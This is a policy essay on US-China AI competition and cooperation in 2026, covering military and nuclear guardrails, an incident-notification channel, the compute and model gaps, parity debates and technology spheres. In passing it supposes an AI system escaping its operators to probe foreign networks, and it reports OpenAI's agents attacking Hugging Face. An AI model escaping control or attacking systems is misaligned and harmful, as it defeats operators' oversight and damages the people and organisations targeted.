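| Guardrail | Reason to comply | Likely sign of a breach | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons decisions | Mostly self-interest, since a false launch would bring ruin | Almost none from outside, apart from leaks or espionage | Both leaders affirmed it in 2024, without a formal agreement |
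| Human involvement in conventional strikes | Mostly the other side's compliance | Captured weapons, or attacks that continue when jamming cuts radio links | Bessent reported an agreement; Xinhua's account of the meeting omits it |
| Notification of AI incidents | Self-interest if an accident could look like an attack; otherwise the other side's compliance | The other government learns of an unreported incident some other way | Both governments agreed to set up a channel |
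| Keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists | Largely self-interest, but with unequal costs | Published model weights, or traces of a model in an attack | Both governments endorse the aim in general terms |

An outsider cannot see whether a person or a program would make the final decision to launch nuclear weapons, because that depends on secret software and procedures. Even an honest government could have trouble defining human control. An officer who has four minutes to accept or reject a computer's recommendation, and no independent information, is involved in the decision but may not control it. The formal agreement that Mazarr and colleagues recommend would be harder for a later president to drop, but it would not make compliance easier to observe. The two governments could do more by telling each other what their officers must check before a launch and how long they have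 to check it.

**Autonomous strikes.** Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes an interview in which Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement three ways. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and finally that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

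These would be very different rules. If an admiral sends two hundred drones to clear a strait and lets them choose which ships to sink, the operation complies with the last rule, because a human launched it, but violates the first. The first rule would also forbid the automatic guns that warships already carry, which shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. No navy is likely to give those up, so the narrower wording is more plausible, and it would leave most uses of autonomous weapons unrestricted.

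Neither army could easily tell whether the other was complying. A drone that waits for a pilot's approval looks the same as one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other overnight. Investigators might learn something from wreckage or a log of who approved each strike, but a government would have to reveal military secrets to let its rival inspect its logs. Competition for AI supremacy might well affect the agreement, contrary to what Bessent said, because a force that waits for human approval will sometimes lose to one that does not.

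**Incident notification.** In the earlier example of a criminal AI agent loose in both countries' power grids, the first warning would go through the incident channel. A government has a selfish reason to send one. If an American system escapes its operators and starts probing Chinese networks, the US government wants the Chinese government to know it was an accident before Chinese generals conclude that it was deliberate. Most incidents are less dangerous and more embarrassing. A laboratory that loses control of a model on its own computers can often fix the problem quietly, and reporting it to the rival would reveal what the model can do and where the laboratory is weak. A government will report such cases only if it expects the same in return.

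Whether one government should warn the other about an AI incident can depend on how they define the term, as a 2026 case shows. That summer, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers around the world. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had prevented his team from using them to defend itself, so it used an open Chinese model. Washington could have treated the attack as a domestic matter between two companies. It could equally have decided that Beijing was entitled to a warning, since Chinese developers publish their work on the platform and the same models might have attacked a Chinese company next.

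No published rule decides such a case. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as late as 17 November, public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Without a threshold, a government can keep quiet about an incident and claim that it was not serious enough to report.

Neither the United States nor China wants criminals or terrorists to have a model that can shut down hospitals or help make a biological weapon. Each has reason to make its own laboratories test models and protect them from theft, whatever the other does. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the two countries compare methods for testing models before release. Bessent mentioned the same subject in a speech on 10 November, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing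 those methods carries some risk, since a test of whether a model can break into a power station also shows an attacker what to look for. Officials could begin by sharing general procedures and withhold the most dangerous details.

Whether companies may publish the weights of a dangerous model is a harder question. Publication would be the easiest of the four breaches to detect, but China would lose more from a ban. MacCarthy and Schonander note that Chinese models are almost all open and that Chinese companies use them to win customers abroad. They warn that Beijing would see American pressure to restrict publication as an attempt to hold back its industry. Anthropic reported in May that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private. If that is right, MacCarthy and Schonander's description may be going out of date, and the two countries' interests would be closer than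 they were.

Washington has meanwhile acted alone. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, the government restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from public use. The government later lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 but continued to limit the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Such restrictions may keep a model from criminals, but they also keep it from Chinese engineers who want to repair their own systems. In the DigiChina forum, Triolo argued that Washington should at least consider giving China access for defensive purposes. He has also called the idea "politically radioactive", and MacCarthy and Schonander would leave it off the agenda. Bessent prefers to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models by keeping American laboratories ahead.

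### The incident channel without published procedures

2026 was productive by the low standard of the previous two years. In January the two governments had no official dialogue on AI. By the end of September they had held one round, scheduled another and agreed in principle on a channel for emergencies. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), saw the working-level and military contacts as an effort to make the relationship less dependent on the two presidents. In 2022 Susan Thornton had found no one in either capital managing the competition. Bessent and He Lifeng now come close to filling that role, at least on AI, though much of their business with each other concerns trade.

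Combining AI with other subjects brings it to people who can speak for their presidents. But it also exposes the AI channel to the next quarrel over tariffs and, unless technical experts do much of the talking, repeats the conditions that MacCarthy and Schonander blame for the failure in Geneva. The channel has survived some disputes so far. Beijing had earlier asked for relief from export controls in return for deeper talks on AI safety, but it accepted the incident channel without any public concession on chips. Washington then tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still called for more coordination on AI safety. All this happened during a trade truce that both countries wanted to preserve, so it is weak evidence of how the channel would fare in a crisis over Taiwan.

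Trump's statements also raise doubts. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. At the time he was also reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen, on the day he spoke of minimum guardrails, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance reports that he also said he would not allow strong rules meant to suppress the technology.

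These positions do not strictly contradict each other. A president can refuse to regulate companies and still accept limits on what armies do with AI, which is roughly how Bessent presents American policy. He has described the guardrails as separate from the contest for supremacy. So far he is right, because none of the announced commitments restricts how powerful a model either country may build. An administration that seeks primacy can therefore accept the commitments without giving up anything it values. For the same reason, the commitments do little to address fears about the race itself.

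The refusal to regulate causes a practical problem for the incident channel. Most serious accidents will start inside private companies, and Washington can warn Beijing only about those it knows of. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a recent executive order that sets up a framework for companies to work with the government on the risks of their models. This could give Washington the information it needs if companies report promptly and in full. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Security Council in September for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Amodei also wanted a global alert system, but only after governments had agreed on a few basic prohibitions and found ways to verify them, whereas Washington and Beijing have started with the alerts.

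The two governments may have written procedures that they prefer to keep private, as Rudd would advise for the most sensitive limits. But companies cannot report incidents without knowing the reporting threshold, so the governments have to share at least that with the laboratories. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention the AI Dialogue session that the two governments had promised for November. A rehearsal would test the channel better than another summit. Officials in Washington could send a practice alert and time how long it takes to reach someone in Beijing with the authority to shut down a model, and officials in Beijing could then do the same.

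## Accepting rough parity with China

Guardrails leave open how far ahead in AI either country may try to get. Advocates of rough parity want the United States to stop seeking a decisive lead and accept a China whose AI is nearly as good, provided neither country's lead grows large enough to threaten the other's basic security. Parity in this sense would allow the United States to stay somewhat ahead, and it could do so for decades.

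The argument for accepting rough parity with China has four premises. A gap in AI matters only if it endangers American security. Nuclear weapons keep the American homeland safe even from a rival with better AI. Any lead is short-lived, so a country gains little by chasing a large one. Finally, an open bid for dominance gives the other side a reason to strike before the bid succeeds. Different writers make different parts of this case, and some would not accept all of it.

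### What counts as a threat

In their essay for CSIS, Lonergan and Jensen think an AI-powered China would not pose "a fundamental threat to the integrity of the U.S. homeland", and they expect the world to have several centres of AI power in the coming decades. By their standard, a Chinese model that writes better software than its American rivals is a commercial problem, and would become a security problem only if China could use it to endanger the United States.

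Others want to protect more. In the podcast interview *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), Colin Kahl, who ran the Pentagon's policy office under Biden, lists the homeland, treaty commitments in Asia, American industry, and a digital world free of censorship. He fears that an American student who asks a Chinese model about the South China Sea may never learn that an international tribunal ruled against China's claims in 2016. Anthropic goes further and warns that if China catches up, authoritarian governments will shape the rules for AI and automate repression.

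The two standards differ most over Taiwan. Kahl says that American plans to defeat a Chinese landing increasingly rely on thousands of cheap, partly autonomous drones. If China's drones had better software, the United States could lose a war over the island without an attack on American soil. Under Lonergan and Jensen's test, that loss might not count as a threat, but a government that means to defend Taiwan would consider it one. Restrainers who have already decided against fighting for Taiwan will find the premise easy to accept, but others will need to hear the case for restraint first.

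### What nuclear deterrence covers

Lonergan and Jensen are confident mainly because of America's nuclear deterrent. In the Asia Society essay, Alvin Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, argues that deterrence should also work against an attacker with superior AI. The leading country would have to use its system in an all-out attack at once, without testing it, or its rival might catch up within weeks or months. Even if the attack disabled China's infrastructure, China's response would devastate the United States. Graylin thinks fear of such retaliation has kept countries from using nuclear weapons in war for eighty years.

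Amodei replies that AI might locate submarines or blind satellites, but this would change a president's mind only if the system worked almost perfectly. If China had 600 warheads and an AI-planned attack destroyed 95 per cent of them, 30 would remain, enough to destroy most large American cities. The attacker might try to shoot those down with AI-guided missile defences, but nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. China is also enlarging its arsenal, so more warheads would probably survive. The premise is therefore stronger than Amodei allows, though it depends on leaders recognising how uncertain such a plan is.

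A more immediate limit of nuclear deterrence is that it does not reliably prevent smaller attacks. Kahl notes that China has planted malicious software in American infrastructure, probably so that it could cut off power in a war. America's nuclear weapons did not prevent that, and few people would believe a threat to use them over a power cut. A China with much better AI could put the United States under heavy pressure in a crisis without threatening its survival.

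### The gap in models

The claim that no lead lasts draws heavily on the history of the atomic bomb. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, who doubts that any AI lead would be decisive. Wang argues that unless the advantage took effect immediately, Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely and the United States would lose its monopoly, as it did with the bomb. Graylin points out that the nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

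Roggeveen accepts the comparison but sees a limit to it. The Second World War would have gone differently if Germany or Japan had built the bomb before the United States, but it is less clear that coming second or third mattered much in the Cold War. Whether an AI lead is decisive therefore depends partly on how the leader intends to use it. The United States had four years to stop the Soviet bomb by force and chose not to, whereas Amodei's coalition would at least use its lead to set terms.

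How long China takes to catch up is easier to measure, though the answer varies with the method. The gap looks small in percentage terms. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. Bloomberg Intelligence measured 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, down from an average of between 10 and 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3 per cent. These figures do not form a single trend, and a few percentage points can hide a large difference if the test is too easy for both models.

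The gap is larger when measured in time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index, on which every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached a similar figure when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had examined, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI 2026). On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. The gap was wider on a private test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, where V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

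On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 looked level with American models only about two months old. Yet DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted. Both DeepSeek and CAISI have a stake in the result, since DeepSeek has a product to sell and CAISI belongs to a government that wants to be ahead. But CAISI's estimate is more reliable, because it chose its tests before it saw the results, and some of them were private, so developers could not have trained their models on those answers.

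China's position may also be weaker in the abilities most useful for an attack. When British and American government testers examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July, they found it well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). By late November, after new American restrictions, commentators expected the overall gap to grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a figure of up to nine months, and Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026) likewise described a lead growing from between three and six months to nine.

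These numbers support a narrower claim than advocates of parity usually make. The American lead has lasted for years, but the United States quickly loses sole possession of any particular ability. Since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. People in both countries can use the open models, but by then the leader will usually have a newer model and may have a stronger one that it has not released. Public comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April.

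Graylin adds that armies are slow to adopt what laboratories invent. The Pentagon can take more than a year to approve a model for classified work, and he cites reports that American officers planned recent operations against Iran with a twenty-month-old Claude model. A lead of seven or eight months can disappear during such a delay. This argument is good for ordinary military competition but less convincing for a decisive weapon, because a president who believed he had one would probably waive the approvals.

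### The gap in compute

China is much further behind in computing power. Kahl wrote in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that American companies controlled about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. Two months earlier, in the interview with Chivvis, he had put the shares at roughly 75 and 15 per cent. By these estimates, American companies have between five and seven times as much compute as Chinese companies.

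Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity in November. They bought satellite images, identified the cooling equipment on each building, and worked out how much heat it could remove and so how much power the computers inside could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips filled the racks.

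They estimated about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, which together equal roughly 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate is rough, with a 90 per cent range from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top figure is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

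China cannot close this gap quickly by making more chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) consider Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030. Epoch AI expects Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to ease, with Nvidia's advantage in usable memory falling from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

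*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, gives one reason why Chinese models trail American ones by only seven months although China has much less compute. The compute a single project can use matters more than a country's total, and American compute is divided among many companies and purposes. By the group's count, Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI between 5 and 10, and DeepSeek barely 1. The Chinese government could narrow the gap at the frontier by pooling its companies' chips, without making more. In the group's scenario *AI 2027*, China does this and stays three to six months behind, even though America has five times as much compute.

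Kahl concludes that neither country will win outright. He expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which America leads in the most advanced models and the services built on them, while China spreads cheaper technology abroad and leads in putting AI into machines. He told Chivvis that China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 35,000 in the United States.

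Kahl predicts something like parity, but a policymaker can believe that dominance is out of reach and still want the largest lead available. Kahl warns against selling China high-end chips. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, he and Mitre doubt that being first will prove decisive, but they still call for strict enforcement of export controls.

### A reason to strike first

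The premise about provoking an attack is the least developed. If Chinese leaders came to believe that an American laboratory was a year away from a system that could disarm them, they would expect each month of waiting to leave them weaker. They might sabotage data centres, blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips, or threaten war unless the project stopped. Repeated American statements about dominance might be enough to convince them that such a system was close, even if it was not.

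This fear is in tension with the claim that no lead will last, because Beijing has no reason to risk a war to prevent an American lead that would soon disappear. An advocate of parity can reply that if an AI lead cannot be decisive, pursuing a big one adds little to American security, and if it can be, pursuing one invites an attack.

The dilemma leaves out two possibilities. A lead might be useful without being decisive, which is roughly what Anthropic claims for a lead of 12 to 24 months. And if a decisive lead is possible, a country that stops pursuing it may lose to one that continues, so accepting parity is safe only if Beijing accepts it too.

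Nuclear deterrence also protects American data centres from open attack, so a frightened Beijing would be more likely to try sabotage that it could deny. Mazarr and colleagues want each government to warn in advance against this kind of interference.

There is little evidence that Beijing now thinks this way. Kahl fears that a policy aimed at the Communist Party's collapse could lead to a catastrophic war, but he is warning about the whole US-China relationship rather than AI. Wang complains that people in San Francisco insist China wants Taiwan for its chip factories, when Beijing had wanted the island for some seventy years before anyone was discussing AI. Graylin describes Chinese companies as busy putting adequate AI to practical use. If he is right, China now has little reason to attack American laboratories, though it would have more if its leaders came to share Silicon Valley's beliefs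 about superintelligence.

Graylin describes the contest as a Stag Hunt, a problem from game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag while the other chases hares gets nothing. Graylin compares superintelligence to the stag and practical uses of AI to the hares. He argues that the United States is pursuing superintelligence alone, and should instead focus on practical uses for now and pursue superintelligence jointly with China later.

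The stag hunt analogy assumes the point in dispute, because a lone hunter in that game cannot catch the stag. People who believe in a decisive advantage think the United States can build superintelligence by itself, and they fear that China can too.

### When a six-month lag becomes decisive

An illustrative calculation shows why people who agree about today's gap can disagree about its importance. If better algorithms normally let a laboratory get the same result each year with a sixth of the compute, then six months of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 2.4, the square root of six. A Chinese laboratory six months behind could therefore match an American one by using about 2.4 times as much compute, if it could get that much.

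If American laboratories hand their research to AI systems and the work goes ten times faster for six months, they would make five years of ordinary progress, a year more than has passed since ChatGPT's release. At a sixfold gain per year, five years of progress is a 7,776-fold gain. Chinese laboratories, still working at the normal speed, would by then have reached only the point where the Americans began, so the gap would have grown from 2.4-fold to about 7,800-fold.

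| Speed of American research for six months | Ordinary progress made | American advantage in efficiency at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 months | 2.4-fold |
| Twice as fast | 1 year | 6-fold |
| Three times as fast | 18 months | 15-fold |
| Ten times as fast | 5 years | About 7,800-fold |

The calculation leaves out several things that would shrink the gap, including the diminishing returns and hardware bottlenecks that Arbel and Tokson expect. Chinese laboratories could also learn from American publications, distil American models or steal their weights. More efficient AI also does not immediately become military power, since a country still has to build the missiles and install the software.

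It also leaves out America's larger supply of compute, which would probably widen the gap. And it assumes the Americans would run their systems at full speed, but a company that feared losing control of them might slow down.

The most important simplification is the assumption that China never speeds up. If Chinese laboratories automated their research six months after the Americans did and got the same tenfold gain, they would still be six months behind, but each of those months would contain ten months of ordinary progress. The 7,800-fold gap would last as long as both kept up the pace, then close within six months once American progress stopped. A fast enough burst of research can therefore create an enormous but temporary advantage.

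The importance of a lead then depends on whether the leader can do something irreversible before the other side catches up. Graylin argues that only an all-out attack would qualify, and that retaliation rules it out. Amodei argues that AI might remove the ability to retaliate. At two or three times the normal speed, this disagreement hardly matters, because the leader's advantage would be similar to or smaller than the differences in computing power the two countries already live with. At ten times, the case for parity requires deterrence to work against weapons that nobody has yet designed.

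### Forecasts at the end of 2026

By December 2026, whether to accept rough parity with China had become the main question in the American debate about technology policy. Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by Rhodium Group on 2 December, describes a spectrum of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI. The spectrum runs from models writing code, as they have done in laboratories for years, to models building their successors without human help. Goujon and Reynolds judge that full automation is not yet possible but may be close.

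Anthropic and many advocates of tight controls expect AI self-improvement within months, according to Goujon and Reynolds. They think the United States has a short time in which its compute advantage can settle the outcome. Jensen Huang, who resigned as head of Nvidia in November, and his allies regard self-improvement as another step in normal AI development and expect no sudden break. Both camps had commercial reasons for their views.

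The evidence so far does not settle whether using AI to do AI research will produce a runaway lead. The Council on Foreign Relations, discussing DeepSeek V4, suggested that the gap might already be widening because American companies were using AI to develop their next models. The index figures are consistent with either view, since the theory predicts a runaway lead only after AI has taken over most of the research.

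Goujon and Reynolds compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. If Washington took a more commercial approach to export controls, the American advantage would peak at sevenfold in 2027 and fall to between three- and fivefold by 2030. If it enforced strict controls, the advantage would reach twelvefold in 2027 and be between five- and seventeenfold in 2030, depending on how many chips China could make itself. Goujon and Reynolds think a muddled path between the two is most likely.

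Therefore, if AI takes over AI research in 2027, it will probably do so while China is very short of compute, which is when rough parity would be hardest to preserve. If the change comes gradually over the 2030s, China has time to build more chips, and the two countries could stay close without any agreement. Someone who expects gradual change can support parity mainly because a large lead would be expensive and hard to keep, but anyone who expects sudden change would also need a way to stop either country from gaining a large lead.

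### What parity would require of each capital

Washington would first have to drop dominance as its stated goal. Lonergan and Jensen would replace it with domestic investment in data, computing power and energy, along with less punitive economic policies abroad. Their reasons are partly practical, because China controls 98 per cent of the world's gallium supply and processes 90 per cent of rare earth minerals, both of which the AI industry needs. China also briefly restricted exports of critical minerals during a trade dispute. A United States that did not feel threatened by Chinese AI would have less reason to provoke such restrictions and would put more effort into partnerships with the countries that make its chips.

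Graylin wants Washington to limit export controls to technology that has military uses or could cause mass casualties, to treat AI as a contest of innovation with some safety rules for American companies, and to open more channels to China on AI safety. The announcements of September 2026 partly met the third request. Graylin accepts that controls might gain time in a war and that officials may know of threats they can't discuss in public.

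Neither programme deals with the tenfold case. If an American company began to pull away at that speed, the United States would be breaking parity even if no official had ordered it. Washington would have to be able and willing to slow the company down, or else share enough of the results to reassure Beijing. Kahl doubts that either government would hold its companies back, because both connect AI leadership with their prosperity and security. Amodei has recently called for speed limits on frontier development. But Goujon and Reynolds note that, by his reasoning, the United States could safely slow down only if China did too, which leads back to tight controls.

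Advocates of parity ask much less of Beijing, and all three of Graylin's changes are for Washington to make. But parity would also require China to give up any attempt at a decisive lead. Graylin describes China's AI companies as fierce competitors with no common plan, but he admits that the state can direct them when it thinks critical interests are at stake. An American president who accepted rough parity would want to know that Beijing was not secretly pooling the companies' chips in one national project, as it does in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

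Kahl thinks this would be very hard to check, because AI will be part of almost everything. Cottier and Bye's work at Horinger suggests that it is partly feasible. Using commercial images and public records, the two researchers located the buildings, identified which ones had started running and estimated the number of chips inside. Intelligence agencies could presumably do better. But the high end of Cottier and Bye's estimate is nearly four times the low end, and photographs of a building's exterior can't show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a new model. American inspectors would need access to the buildings or their records to find out, and China would expect the same access in the United States.

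## Tacit American and Chinese spheres of technology

Two countries with roughly equal AI could still quarrel over which of them supplies other countries. Under the proposal for spheres of technology, the United States and China would keep competing for customers, but neither would try to drive the other's AI stack out of a country that has chosen it. Neither would formally declare this policy.

In 2020, after a long American lobbying campaign and American sanctions on Huawei, Britain ordered its phone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by 2027. Under a policy of tolerance, Washington would not run a similar campaign against a Chinese cloud service or language model. It could still offer the British a better product or lend them the money to buy it. Warnings about Chinese spying are harder to classify, because an honest warning can look the same as a pretext.

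The understanding would be tacit because a formal one would have to list the countries in each sphere. Few governments would agree to be listed, and an American president who signed it would seem to be handing other countries' populations to Beijing. But without a written agreement, each side would have to infer the rules from the other's behaviour, and they could disagree in good faith about whether anyone had broken them.

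A classical sphere of influence is a region from which a great power excludes its rivals, by force if necessary. When Hungary tried to leave the Soviet sphere in 1956, Soviet troops invaded and the United States did not intervene. A sphere of technological influence would have no borders and would not be exclusive. A country could buy American chips, run Chinese models on them, and switch suppliers later.

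The nearest precedent may be what the historian Geir Lundestad called an "empire by invitation". An essay in Asia Times applies the phrase to the decades after the Second World War, when many states accepted American influence in return for financial and technical help. The essay adds that Washington often used military and subversive power, so states did not always accept that influence freely.

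Hardly anyone has openly advocated spheres of this kind for AI, so the proposal has received little of the detailed criticism that Rudd's framework did. *Technology Empires and the Race to Cement Dominance* (Ruehl, 2025) describes how the two powers are trying to secure their own spheres, but it does not urge them to respect each other's.

### Where the stack can be divided

Chips are the easiest part of the AI stack to divide between an American and a Chinese sphere, since few firms make the best ones and customs officers can stop them at a border. But China has few to export, because Huawei makes too few to meet demand even within China. Until that changes, most countries that prefer Chinese AI will have to run it on American chips, and Washington can limit how many they get.

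Data centres are the part of a technological sphere most like territory. They stay in one place, and the host government can inspect them. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), Washington agreed in November 2026 to license up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence".) Qatar's national AI company is allowed 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run there. The deal sets rules on physical and remote access and requires operators to check who their customers are. Terms like these let a supplier keep its rival out of a data centre in a third country, much as a classical power kept rival navies out of a port.

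Cloud computing lets chips in one country serve users in another. A company in Jakarta can rent processors in Malaysia or Virginia. Providers can turn away customers they know to be Chinese, but a customer can hide its identity behind a shell company. A government can also split its work between providers, keeping tax records with an American one and school software with a Chinese one, so that it belongs fully to neither sphere.

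Division fails most clearly with open-weight models, because neither government can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, tracked such models through software projects, scientific papers and patents. Chinese and American developers adopted the major open models at similar rates just after release, though growth levelled off sooner among the Americans. Researchers in the two countries engaged with Chinese models about equally often in scientific papers.

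American patents hardly ever mention Chinese models. Jin and colleagues suspect that patents understate the models' commercial use, because lawyers have reasons to keep Chinese models out of legal documents, and researchers at American companies discuss them in their papers. Chinese AI is therefore already in use at the centre of any American sphere. Last summer, Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

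A model's nationality can also become unclear. Developers often fine-tune open models, training them further for particular tasks. In every size class that Jin and colleagues examined, the best fine-tuned versions repeatedly matched or beat the official releases. If engineers in Nairobi retrained Alibaba's Qwen on Swahili medical notes and sold the result to hospitals, it would be hard to say whose stack the hospitals were using.

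American pressure may have made AI models harder to divide into American and Chinese spheres. Programmers "fork" a project when they copy its code to build on it. Jin and colleagues found that, around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for language-model projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The timing does not prove that export controls caused the increase, but a company that cannot count on foreign chips or closed models has good reason to prefer a model it can run and alter itself.

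This could change if Chinese laboratories stop publishing open models. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, cites reports that Beijing is considering tighter controls on exports of its most advanced models. If it adopts them, each country's strongest systems would be available only as services, which it could withhold from the other's customers. Older open models would still circulate everywhere.

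American and Chinese suppliers can share technical standards, such as the format in which one program sends data to another, even if they divide into separate spheres. Customers who buy from both sides benefit from common formats. But the White House's Action Plan treats standards as something to compete for, as does a commentary in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The commentary, quoted by Asia Times, says China will earn its standing in shaping AI's "norms, rules and standards of access".

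### The contest for customers in 2026

American policy currently points away from tolerating a Chinese sphere. The stated goals of the AI export programme that Washington launched in October 2025 include reducing other countries' dependence on AI from foreign adversaries, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. The government asks companies to form consortia that can supply every layer of the technology, from hardware and data to models, security and applications. The programme had received 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

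The Commerce Department chose 33 consortia on 16 November. American officials will offer the consortia's packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", with faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, according to Stan (2026) in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. The number is better evidence of American supply than of foreign demand. Only 19 companies lead the 33 groups, and selection brings government support but no contracts, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

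A second route, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies seek support for a single deal and supply only the layers the buyer wants. This amounts to accepting that many countries will mix suppliers.

China's main advance was diplomatic. On 16 July, 29 countries, including China, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Some press accounts refer to AI partnerships with 28 nations because they don't count China itself. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

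WAICO is a body for cooperation and governance, so joining it does not make a country a Chinese customer. Its founders include Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, which are also among the five countries for which Washington began to require new chip licences in November (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Counting all of WAICO's members as part of China's sphere would include several countries where American chips are in heavy demand.

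### Malaysia

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) notes that some of its projects depend on demand from Chinese companies. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times finding that a company called Speedmatrix ran American chips, made by Nvidia, on behalf of China's Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by Malaysia's YTL. Malaysia is also one of five South-East Asian founders of WAICO, a China-led AI group, according to *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026).

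Selling to both sides became harder in November, when American scrutiny of chip smuggling increased. Bankers said about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, told operators to comply with the new American rules. He also asked Washington how the rules applied to data centres that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). His government was already considering a law to let it monitor the use of advanced chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026).

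Tolerance would protect Malaysia's right to use Chinese AI, but not necessarily China's use of American chips in Malaysia. Washington could let a Malaysian ministry run Qwen and still forbid Alibaba to train the next Qwen on Nvidia processors in Johor, because that restriction would limit China's access to compute, not the ministry's choice of AI. It would still hurt Malaysian data center landlords who rely on rent from Chinese tenants.

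| Part of the stack | What Washington would have to accept in Malaysia | What Beijing would have to accept in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Purchases of Huawei chips, once Huawei has enough to sell | Checks on where Nvidia chips go and who uses them |
| Data centres and cloud | Chinese providers serving Malaysian customers | American providers that turn Chinese customers away |
| Models | Ministries running DeepSeek or Qwen, even on American chips | Ministries buying closed American models |
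| Standards | Membership of WAICO | Adoption of American security rules for data centres |

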